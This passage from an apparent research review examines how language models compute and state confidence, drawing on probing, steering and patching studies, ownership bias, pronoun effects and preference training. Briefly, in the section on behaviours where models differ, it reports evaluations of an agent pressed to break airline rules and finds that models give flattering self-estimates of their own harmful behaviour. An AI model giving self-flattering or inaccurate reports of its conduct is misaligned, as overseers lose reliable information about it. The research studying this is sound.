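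Without any reasoning, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.80, but also raised accuracy from 41% to 63%. The factual questions give a cleaner comparison because about 200 tokens of reasoning left accuracy almost the same (51% and 53%) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten short answers with a similar amount of compute, had an AUROC of 0.89 on these questions.

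Podolak and Verma then gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning from DeepSeek's model without the final answer. GPT-4o-mini listed every answer the reasoning considered and estimated how likely DeepSeek's model was to give each one. The researchers treated a more even spread of probability as a sign of less certainty. When GPT-4o-mini read about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure predicted the DeepSeek model's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the DeepSeek model's own stated confidence.

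Podolak and Verma conclude that the model cannot directly access its own uncertainty. In their view, it has to put the alternatives into words first, and its stated confidence then summarizes text that anyone could read. The near tie in AUROC fits this account, but the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.57, and equally good estimates can still rank the questions quite differently. DeepSeek's model may have had information that it did not write down, while GPT-4o-mini may have compensated with its own knowledge of the subjects. Combining the two estimates would show whether DeepSeek's contains information that GPT-4o-mini's lacks.

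The weak result without reasoning doesn't show that the information was missing at that point. The probes described earlier detected signs of coming success in other models' activations before those models wrote anything. Semantic entropy also did well here on answers given without reasoning, so the model's spread of possible answers already contained useful information that its immediate numerical estimate didn't reflect.

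### Does an attempt count as self-knowledge?

Moran and Whiting say that frontier models' self-assessments do not differ from one another. They ask whether a model can sense its abilities without using them, as a person can be sure of knowing a name before recalling it. A model that reports it can solve a problem only after solving it has shown the ability, but not a separate sense of it. The distinction also matters in practice, because a system that sends each question to the cheapest model able to answer it gains little if every model must work out the answer before reporting whether it can.

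On the other hand, a person who wants to know whether they remember the capital of Burkina Faso will usually try to remember it, and someone else's attempt would not tell them. A model's attempt likewise draws on what it has stored and the methods it can carry out, so the result is model-side information in the sense used here. Excluding it would also require a distinction that is hard to draw, because a network may retrieve the answer in its middle layers without writing anything. Confidence based on that retrieval would still rest on an attempt.

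Privileged access is harder to claim, at least for written attempts, because GPT-4o-mini did about as well with the reasoning as the model that wrote it. Even if only the first model could have produced that reasoning, other models can read it, just as anyone in the room could read the sleeper's temperature in the thermometer example.

Attempting a problem may mostly show a model whether reasoning models in general can solve it. If so, one reasoning model's attempt should predict another's success about as well as the first model's. The MATH results for pairs of reasoning models suggest this, but these models may have differed on too few problems to be sure.

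## How does a model arrive at the confidence it states?

When a model gives a short answer and then rates its confidence without first reasoning in writing, there is no reasoning to read, and the rating has to come from computation inside the network. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced this computation, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They asked whether the model works out its confidence only on request or earlier, once the answer is complete. They also asked whether stated confidence is a readout of the probabilities the model gave to its answer's tokens or a separate evaluation of the answer.

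### First-order and second-order accounts

The distinction between a readout and a separate evaluation comes from research on how people and animals make decisions. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the decision. When a person judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, their confidence is how strongly the evidence of motion favored one side. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a further evaluation that uses partly separate information. This would explain how a typist can sense a slip just after hitting the wrong key.

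On the first-order account, a language model's stated confidence is a readout of token probabilities. On the second-order account, it comes from evaluating the finished answer, for instance by how well it fits the question. This is a weaker sense of "second-order" than the one Singh and colleagues require for introspection, in which a model has a state about another of its own states. A model can check whether "Ouagadougou" fits a question about Burkina Faso's capital without representing anything about itself.

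### From the answer to the rating

Gemma first answered trivia questions in a few words. A second prompt then contained the question and its answer, a line break, instructions to rate its confidence with one of ten phrases, and a final colon, after which Gemma wrote its choice. These ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that point. The newline after the answer comes before the instructions, so if the activations there already represent confidence, the model computed it before reading the instructions. But the prompt opened by introducing an answer the model had given earlier, which may encourage some checking.

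Kumaran and colleagues began with steering, which adds a direction to the activations to see whether the output changes. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right from wrong. Adding the direction at the newline raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the newline had no effect. Steering the last token of the answer also worked, but the researchers set that position aside because it holds the answer as well as any evaluation of it.

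Patching damages the input and then restores one piece to see whether that piece is enough to bring back the original behavior. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, high confidence ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the newline's original activations at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered none. Restoring the final colon's activations recovered nearly all of it, but only in later layers, and the model writes its rating directly from those activations.

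Noising tests whether a position is needed by replacing its activations with an uninformative average. Noising the newline partly disrupted the ratings, most at layer 25, and so did noising the colon after layer 30. Noising the token after the newline had no effect.

The newline might still carry the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers moved the newline's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered the confidence rating on the new question, and those from a high-confidence trial raised it. Both shifts were larger than the change caused by activations from a trial with the same confidence as the new one. The effect peaked at layer 26. This is the best evidence that the newline carries something like confidence, because the question and answer being rated stayed the same.

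Finally, the researchers blocked attention to stop one token from drawing on another. They did this with the full prompt, which had more than a hundred tokens of instructions, and with a short one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often the first token of the rating changed.

| Blocked connection | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | Both | About 10% |
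| Final colon to token after newline (control) | Both | About 10% |
| Final colon to newline | Full | No more than control |
| Final colon to newline | Short | About 21% |
| Newline to answer | Short | About 20% |
| All later tokens to newline | Full | 20% |
| All later tokens to answer | Full | 70% |
| All later tokens except newline to answer | Full | 40% |

The model seems to pass information to the final colon through intermediate tokens, rather than compute the rating there directly from the question and answer. In the short prompt, the newline takes information from the answer at layers 22 to 28, and the colon takes information from the newline at layers 30 to 36. In the full prompt, the information probably passes through the instructions in between.

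The last row suggests that the newline is not the only route. When only the newline could still read the answer, 40% of ratings changed, so other tokens normally draw on the answer too. Some of these tokens are in the instructions, so the model may do part of the evaluation after the request. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe early storage as the main route to a rating.

### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

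To compare the two accounts of what confidence consists of, Kumaran and colleagues predicted stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and their minimum. Together these explained 10% of its variance. They then added the newline's activations:

share added by activations = R²(probabilities and activations) − R²(probabilities)

Activations at layer 40 added 38 percentage points. Steering, patching or noising the activations at the colon just before the answer, which determine the answer's first token, did not change the ratings. Both results count against the ratings being a simple readout of token probabilities.

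A richer evaluation is not necessarily better. Token probabilities separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The 38 points also come from layer 40, well above the layers where changing the newline changed the rating, so the model may not use all of that information. Probes could read confidence at other positions even though interventions there had no effect.

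The null result before the answer matters for self-knowledge because the small self-advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found came from activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered. If stated confidence makes little use of those activations, a model could have some private information about its chances of being right that its ratings don't reflect. But the information could reach the newline by another path, such as through the tokens of a name in the question.

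Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern as Gemma, with weaker steering effects. Gemma's newline played a similar role on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, patching and swapping worked at the newline but noising had no effect. Information about the coming rating built up over the written reasoning, and the end of the reasoning held about as much as the newline did. The model can therefore probably recover its confidence from the reasoning when the newline is disturbed.

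### Checking answers from elsewhere

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether the newline signal also helps a model notice mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer correct or incorrect, and then answered again. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

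Token probabilities did not help predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Gemma's stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe at the newline was better still (0.96). These scores measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is right. Across all the answers, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

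One argument for a second-order account is that a first-order system could never detect its own errors, because it gives the answer it chose a higher probability than any other. This is convincing when there are only two options. With many possible answers, the chosen one may have a probability of just 20%, and a first-order system could use that number alone to flag the answer as probably wrong. The verdicts on wrong answers are better evidence for a second-order account, since token probabilities do not predict them.

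Gemma also judged wrong answers that GPT-4o had written, introduced as "the candidate's answer". The comparison used 1,929 questions:

| Wrong answer | Share that Gemma accepted |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| GPT-4o's, plausible | 31% |
| GPT-4o's, related but clearly wrong | 11% |
| GPT-4o's, from an unrelated field | 2% |

A probe trained only on Gemma's own answers predicted Gemma's verdicts on the clearly wrong answers, which it did not write, with an AUROC of 0.84. The signal therefore carries over to answers from other sources. The table doesn't show that Gemma is better at judging those answers than its own, because Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, while its own errors come from questions it couldn't.

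One result in the follow-up concerns the model more than the answer. Among wrong answers that Gemma went on to change, the newline probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence was near chance at 0.52. The probe reached 0.68 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake.

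Question difficulty could also explain this result, since a mistake about a famous subject is easier to fix than one about an obscure subject. The probe's score rose above 0.8 when GPT-4o had written the wrong answer, but Gemma usually knew the right answer already, so the probe could have scored this well just by recognizing easy questions. The researchers also compared the probe with a second probe that predicts how often Gemma answers a question correctly in 20 attempts, and found that the two directions were almost exactly at right angles. They take this to mean that the signal is not a proxy for difficulty.

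### Do separate directions mean separate information?

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) also relies on evidence that two directions inside a model are nearly at right angles. In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one prompt told the model to solve a problem, and another told it to rate its chance of success without solving the problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one probe explained 55% of the variance in how often the model succeeded, and another explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

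Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but fails to use it when it states its confidence. Right angles alone do not establish this. If w and v are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations, the correlation between the two readings is

correlation = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

The cosine between two probe directions leaves out Σ, the covariance of the activations, so probes at right angles can still give correlated readings. For example, if each probe reads a different single number in the activations, and those two numbers have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the readings have the same correlation even though the cosine is zero. Small cosines are also normal in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in Gemma's activations, which contain 5,376 numbers, typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude.

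Miao and Ungar ran stronger checks, using ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets was 0.40. The two kinds of information are therefore largely separate in this model, though somewhat related.

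They also steered stated confidence. On math problems, Mistral 7B's stated confidence was 23% under the strongest downward push and 99% under the strongest upward push. But they derived the steering direction by comparing the same questions under instructions that encouraged high or low ratings, such as one telling the model to be "extremely uncertain" about its mathematics. The direction may therefore encode compliance with such instructions as much as any assessment of the problem.

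Finally, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer each rating. Mistral's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.03, and Qwen's from 0.36 to 0.11. This is a practical way to get better ratings, but they had trained the probe on the model's graded attempts. The procedure puts the probe's estimate into the model's output, which doesn't show that the model could have accessed that estimate unaided.

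One of their claims seems to contradict the finding that reasoning improves confidence. When they requested both a rating and a solution in a single prompt, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were broadly opposite, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they requested the rating first and took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect may come from the prompt's wording or from the model preparing to solve the problem.

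The gap between probes and ratings can be very wide in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave its top rating to nearly 98% of its trivia answers. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, while a probe on the answer's last token reached 0.84. Cacioli too interprets this gap as the model failing to express information it has. But the probe was trained on 2,000 graded answers, and the model had no such grades to base its ratings on, so some of the gap may reflect the probe's training.

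### Circuits that push confidence up

Ratings may also be poor because part of the network favors high numbers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with the true ones and measured the change in the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They kept the cases in which the true answer made the model much less confident, then traced which connections in the network accounted for the difference.

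The 3,000 highest-ranked connections, under 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them reduced the preference for high numbers by 74% to 79%. The parts that had a clear effect on their own were mostly in the middle and late layers. Eight of the ten highest-ranked parts in Qwen, and seven of the ten in Llama, were the same on all three question sets.

Reducing the influence of the top ten parts lowered calibration error on one dataset from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama, with smaller gains on MMLU. Brier scores also improved, but both measures can improve when every rating falls toward the model's overall accuracy, so the ratings may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better than before.

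Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. If so, the circuit would reflect something about the model but would not help identify which answers to trust, because raising every confidence rating equally leaves their order unchanged. The conclusion is limited, however, because the researchers searched for the circuit in cases where the model preferred its own mistake to the correct answer, and confidence in correct answers may arise differently.

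### Does the model act on its confidence?

A probe can find a confidence signal in a model even if the model doesn't use that signal to decide what to do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether models do use it, with 1,000 four-option factual questions. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first had to answer every question, and in a later round they could abstain. When it could abstain, GPT-4o did so on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer them all.

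GPT-4o's confidence in its first-round choice, taken from its token probabilities, predicted whether it would abstain. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Question difficulty added little to the prediction once the researchers had accounted for confidence. But they measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 runs, with the options in different orders, rather than by other models' results. The comparison therefore can't separate questions that are hard for GPT-4o in particular from questions that are hard for models in general.

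When steered, Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7% of the time under the strongest push toward high confidence. However, the steering direction came from comparing trials in which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with trials in which it barely did. Pushing along this direction should reduce abstention whether the direction encodes confidence or just a willingness to answer. The paper attributes 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers, but this is also close to restating the result, because the model abstains when the abstain option has the highest probability.

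The findings on stated confidence avoid this problem because the models gave their ratings in a separate prompt, without an option to abstain. For all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention beyond what token probabilities could, even though they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's decision to abstain therefore seems to draw on some of the same evaluation as its stated confidence.

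The study found no sign that this evaluation includes privileged knowledge of whether the answer is correct. Gemma's activations just before its answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and any information they held about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. The researchers conclude that abstention follows the model's confidence rather than such knowledge.

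### Whose success does the signal track?

The newline's activations depend only on the model and the preceding text. If a person types the same answer after the same question, the activations are identical, so the signal cannot indicate who wrote the answer. In this respect it resembles an internal version of P(True). The model evaluates the answer internally, but it can do the same for anyone's answer, and another model with similar knowledge could run much the same check.

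The signal may still contain information about the model. Gemma's signal that "Ouagadougou" fits the question depends on what Gemma has stored, and it might reflect how reliably Gemma can recall the name. Testing this would require a second model to read the same answers, which neither study by Kumaran and colleagues included.

Two models of similar accuracy, A and B, could read the same correct answers, limited to questions that each model gets right at least sometimes. The question, the wording and the correctness of the answer would then be the same for both. Let r_A and r_B be how often each model gives the right answer in repeated attempts, and let c_A and c_B be the readings of their newline signals, put on a common scale. The quantity to measure is

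cov(c_A − c_B, r_A − r_B)

This covariance should be clearly positive if each signal tracks its own model's reliability. It should be close to zero if both signals measure only how well known the fact is and the models succeed equally often at each level of difficulty. Moran and Whiting applied the same logic to yes-or-no replies.

Using only correct answers avoids a confound. If the models also judged each other's mistakes, model B might detect model A's error only because B does not make the same error, which could hide any self-knowledge A has.

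A positive covariance would not show whether the model uses this part of the signal when it states its confidence. The swapping experiment could test that with a stricter choice of questions. In the original version, high-confidence donors may have come from easier questions. The new donors and recipients would both have correct answers, on questions that are equally hard for other models, but this model would recall one answer reliably and the other only occasionally. If its stated confidence followed the donor's reliability, the rating would carry information about this model that general difficulty could not provide.

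## Does it matter that the model is asked about itself?

Neither a probe, which reads a model's activations, nor the P(IK) value head, which outputs a single number, requires asking the model about itself. Stated confidence requires a question, which usually contains the word "you". Zhao and colleagues, who traced the circuit behind inflated ratings, repeated part of their search on Qwen2.5-3B with three other wordings, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?" Between six and eight of the ten highest-ranked parts stayed the same. But every new wording contained "you" or "your answer", so the comparison can't show what effect those words have. Other prompts mix perspectives, such as the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which shows the model "your previous answer" and then asks how likely "the answer above" is to be correct.

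Addressing the model as "you" could have at least three effects, of which only the first would give access to self-knowledge. It might lead the model to use information about itself, in which case its confidence should track its own successes better than other models' successes. It might raise or lower confidence overall, which would change calibration but not the ranking of answers. Or it might change the kind of reply, for example from an estimate to a declaration.

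### The same answer from the assistant and the user

In a chat, markers in the text separate the user's turns from the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used these turns to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it.

The researchers gave four-option MMLU questions to six instruction-tuned open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters. In one condition, an option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just chosen it. In the other, the user supplied both the question and the answer. The model rated all four options, one at a time, in both conditions. The researchers also ran the test on GPT-5.2.

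| Method | Extra confidence in assistant's answer, six open models | ECE, user's answer | ECE, assistant's answer | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.190 | 0.288 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.429 | 0.608 | 11.2 points |
| Seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.240 | 0.501 | 22.2 points |

The size of the effect varied widely. It was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages and 46 points for Qwen3 30B's phrases.

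*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* calls this an ownership bias and recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. The recommendation may well be good, but the MMLU figures overstate its benefit. Exactly one option in four is correct, so the average rating should be 25%. The percentage ratings averaged 79% for the assistant's answers and 61% for the user's. With ratings that high, almost anything that lowers them improves calibration. The Brier score for percentages improved by 0.195, but a uniform drop from 79% to 61% would alone improve it by about 0.16. The researchers did not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the ratings also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

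This problem is less likely to affect their tests on math problems, common misconceptions and open-ended questions, because there the model rated a single answer. The average gaps in confidence were smaller in these tests, at 8 to 20 points, but ECE was still 0.06 to 0.18 lower when the answer came from the user.

A model that treats the assistant's turn as a record of its own choice has reason to give that answer a higher confidence rating, because a random MMLU option is right 25% of the time, while an option that one of these models chose is right 58% to 83% of the time. The inference fails in this experiment because the researchers put every option in the assistant's turn, including the three wrong ones. Even where it holds, it raises confidence in every answer equally, because it relies only on the model usually being right.

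For percentages and phrases, the prompt asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's. The turn and the wording may therefore each account for part of the gap. The researchers contrast their result with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, but the user in their prompts never claimed to believe the answer.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studies answers that a model had chosen itself. Gemma 3 12B picked one of two latitudes for a city, then made a final choice after a second message, which in most conditions gave advice supposedly from another model. It switched answers 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when the conversation showed "xx" instead. The effect disappeared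 when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, so merely seeing an answer does not make the model stick to it.

Confidence also falls if the model gives its estimate without answering. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 hard factual questions in sets of ten. Its estimates averaged 78% when it answered each set and then estimated how many answers were correct, but 25% when it only estimated how many it could answer. Its accuracy was 36% both times. The prompt that produced the lower figure asked what "you" can answer, so the word "you" alone does not cause overconfidence.

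### "You" and "capable AI agents in general"

*Strangers to Themselves*, discussed earlier for its comparison of self-forecasts with an outside analyst, also changed the subject of the question while keeping all other information the same. The study tested six small to mid-size models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each both with reasoning off and with low reasoning effort. The researchers queried them between June and August 2026.

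The evaluation that most closely resembles confidence estimation, out of the nine, measured accuracy in different MMLU subjects. Each model saw the exact questions and predicted its chance of answering each one correctly. The researchers averaged the predictions within each subject and correlated these averages with measured accuracy across 23 subjects.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's accuracy |
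|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.43 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy, averaged | 0.83 |

Averaging removes noise, as it did in Moran and Whiting's comparison, so the 0.62 doesn't mean that other models have more information about the target than it has about itself. The comparison of 0.43 with 0.40 isolates the effect of the pronoun, and it looks like strong evidence that "you" adds nothing.

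It is actually very weak evidence, because these models hardly differ in which subjects they find hard. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of the reliable variation in a model's results is specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's results and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given the noise from measuring each subject with only 20 questions. The share for accuracy is about 0.04 and r is 0.83, so c is about 0.85. A predictor that already uses the other models' average accuracy could therefore raise its correlation by only about 0.02, even with perfect information about how this model differs from the others.

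A model with a poorer sense of general difficulty would not gain much either. The model-specific part makes up about 0.04 × 0.85², or 0.029, of the variance in measured accuracy. Suppose the prediction about AI agents in general, with its correlation of 0.40, contains none of this part. Adding perfect knowledge of it would then give at best

√(0.40² + 0.029) ≈ 0.43

The models reached this correlation when asked about themselves. The match is not evidence of self-knowledge, since a difference of 0.03 is well within the noise. But it means that this test cannot distinguish perfect self-knowledge from none.

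Averaging over subjects also removes much of the information that matters for confidence in a single answer. Two models can each get 15 of 20 history questions right but miss different ones. The smaller models that Ashuach and colleagues compared disagreed on about a fifth of factual questions, which leaves far more room for self-knowledge than a share of 0.04 does.

### Behaviors on which models differ more

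The other evaluations concern conduct, such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and some have a much larger model-specific share. It is about 0.97 for a test in which the model plays an airline's customer-service agent and users press it to break the rules. Across all nine evaluations, predictions made from the exact test material had an average correlation with behavior of 0.24 when models were asked about themselves and 0.28 when they were asked about AI agents in general. The models' answers about themselves fit their own behavior (0.27) only slightly better than they fit other models' behavior (0.25).

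The airline test, which matters most here, is an exception to the averages. On that test, asking the model about itself gave better predictions of rule-breaking (0.11 against −0.09) and of how often it would pass the customer to a human (0.22 against 0.02). Each score is based on only seven tasks per model, so the difference may be due to chance, but it makes the null result less secure than the overall average suggests.

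The two questions also differed in more than their subject, and the description before them still used "you". The researchers therefore rewrote the description in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. They ran this version on the six smaller models, using tasks set aside for developing their methods. The table gives average correlations with behavior.

| Description | Subject of the question | Description only | With exact test material |
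|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | The model | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Second person | AI assistants | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Third person | The model | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Third person | AI assistants | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison. Changing the subject made a difference of 0.01 in each column, and the 95% intervals stay within 0.08 of zero.

Models answered quite differently when asked about themselves. With the second-person description alone, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI assistants. Models tend to answer a question about "you" with a statement of policy ("I would not") and a question about assistants with an estimate of frequency. To test whether the change reflected any self-knowledge, the researchers correlated the difference between the two answers with how far the model's behavior departed from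 the other models' average. The four correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05.

Models also gave more flattering estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rate to be 15 points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the test material. On accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, they rated themselves 7 points higher from the description and 2 points higher when they saw the questions. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

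The 2-point shift comes from the setup closest to ordinary confidence estimation, and it is much smaller than the 16 to 27 points in the ownership experiment. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast suggests that the apparent author of an answer matters much more than the pronoun in the question. A small effect of "you" could also easily be an effect of rewording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much confidence varies across prompts with the same meaning in 11 models, including GPT-4o. Rewording the request for confidence gave stated confidence a typical standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with about 1 point for rewording the request for an answer.

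### Personas and borrowed confidence

A chat model will also write "I" as someone else. Xu and colleagues told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to act as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In separate prompts, the models answered sets of ten science questions and estimated how many they would get right. All three gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy barely changed. Llama and Claude also gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, while GPT-4o's estimates varied much less.

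A low estimate is sensible for a real layman, but a model playing one still has all its stored knowledge when it answers the questions, so the estimate is wrong about the model's own success. Here, first-person wording draws the estimate away from information about the model, because the model reports the character's confidence but answers with its own knowledge.

Asking in the third person does not reliably help either. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid favoritism by telling the model that "a language model" had been asked the question, then asking how certain it was of "the model's answer". They tested the parts of this prompt on text-davinci-003, an early preference-trained OpenAI model. Adding the third-person wording to a plain verbal scale lowered the correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities on all five question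 sets, and the average fell from 0.32 to 0.28. When the prompt also listed the answer options, the third-person wording raised the correlation on two sets and lowered it on three. These correlations measure agreement with token probabilities, not with correctness, and the prompt still asked how certain "you" are.

First-person statements of confidence can affect what a model does even when they have no basis. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped reasoning models just before they finished thinking and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool for help. In nine open Qwen, Gemma and GLM models with up to 32 billion parameters, inserting doubt rather than confidence raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro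 and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

A model that knew its own abilities would accept the doubt on problems it couldn't solve and reject it on problems it could. In the open models, a median of 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability, judged by whether it had solved the problem without a tool. This was only 2 points better than changing decisions at random. The first-person sentence usually influenced the models more than the same message attributed to an expert. A first-person statement thus seems to carry some authority in a model's reasoning, whether or not anything inside the model supports it.

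### Is the first person necessary?

A model's estimate can reflect information about itself even when the prompt names another model. In a further test in *Strangers to Themselves*, six models saw exact MMLU questions and predicted how a named model would do on them. Their predictions about another model correlated more with their own accuracy (0.28) than with that model's (0.21). The researchers' explanation is that reading a question triggers some of the processing needed to answer it, and that this affects the prediction whichever model the prompt names.

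Naming the model itself may still have helped. When a model was asked about itself by name, its predictions correlated at 0.41 with its accuracy, so the leak doesn't account for the whole advantage. But these figures come from the subjects used to develop the methods. On those subjects, the models' ordinary self-predictions also fit their own accuracy better than other models' accuracy, by 0.17. That advantage shrank to 0.03 on the subjects held back for the final test.

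The best evidence that asking a model about itself matters comes from research on a different kind of self-report. Researchers add a direction for some concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen detected such changes less often when the prompt placed them in a separate entity called "Chat" than when the question was about Qwen itself. A shorter version of the third-person prompt raised the detection rate much closer to the first-person level, though often not all the way. This made the researchers less confident that the difference between the two framings shows direct access to internal states.

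Confidence estimates do not require first-person wording. Probes do not use it, and changing "you" to AI agents in general has not clearly reduced accuracy. First-person wording most clearly adds bias. Models give flattering self-reports, and they report higher confidence when an answer appears to be their own. The wording may also add a little information, but this remains open because the experiments that changed the subject compared average rates, where question-by-question differences between models largely cancel out. A better test would use the questions on which two equally accurate models disagree, and ask how likely "you" are, and how likely a capable model is, to answer each one correctly. If "you" draws on information about the model itself, the first estimate should have the higher AUROC on those questions.

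## What does preference training do to confidence?

A chat model learns to talk about itself after pretraining. In instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), the base model learns to imitate good responses to requests, using the same word-by-word loss as in pretraining. Preference training then replaces imitation with reward. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly.

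Preference training could raise or lower all of a model's confidence estimates, which would change calibration but not the ranking of answers. It could also make confidence differ less between right and wrong answers, which would lower AUROC. Or it could change how much the estimates reflect the model rather than only the question, which an AUROC over all questions could easily miss. Most studies report calibration error, which mainly detects an overall rise or fall in confidence.

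### Repairing the scale

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it much less well after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two calibration plots. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2022 in an RLHF model trained to be helpful and harmless. They found that raising the temperature of the model's probabilities to 2.5 largely fixed the mismatch on three different evaluations.

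Temperature divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. With two options, it divides the log-odds:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

At T = 2.5, a confidence of 99% becomes 86% and one of 90% becomes 71%. The order of the answers by confidence doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. If RLHF had only multiplied the log-odds by 2.5, it would have distorted the scale of the confidences without losing any information.

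The argument is weaker with more than two options, because the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on one question and splits the rest evenly among three others. On a second question, it gives 60% to its top answer, 38% to a rival and 1% to each of the other two. At a temperature of 2.5, the top answers get 42% and 45%, so the second question now has the higher confidence. Temperature can therefore change how questions rank by confidence, even though it never changes which option comes first within a question.

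In free text, temperature acts on every token, and many wordings express the same answer. Preference training may teach a model to write "The capital is Paris" instead of "Paris", which changes the token probabilities without changing how sure the model is of the city. If a model writes "95%" after every answer, no rescaling of that number can rank the answers by confidence.

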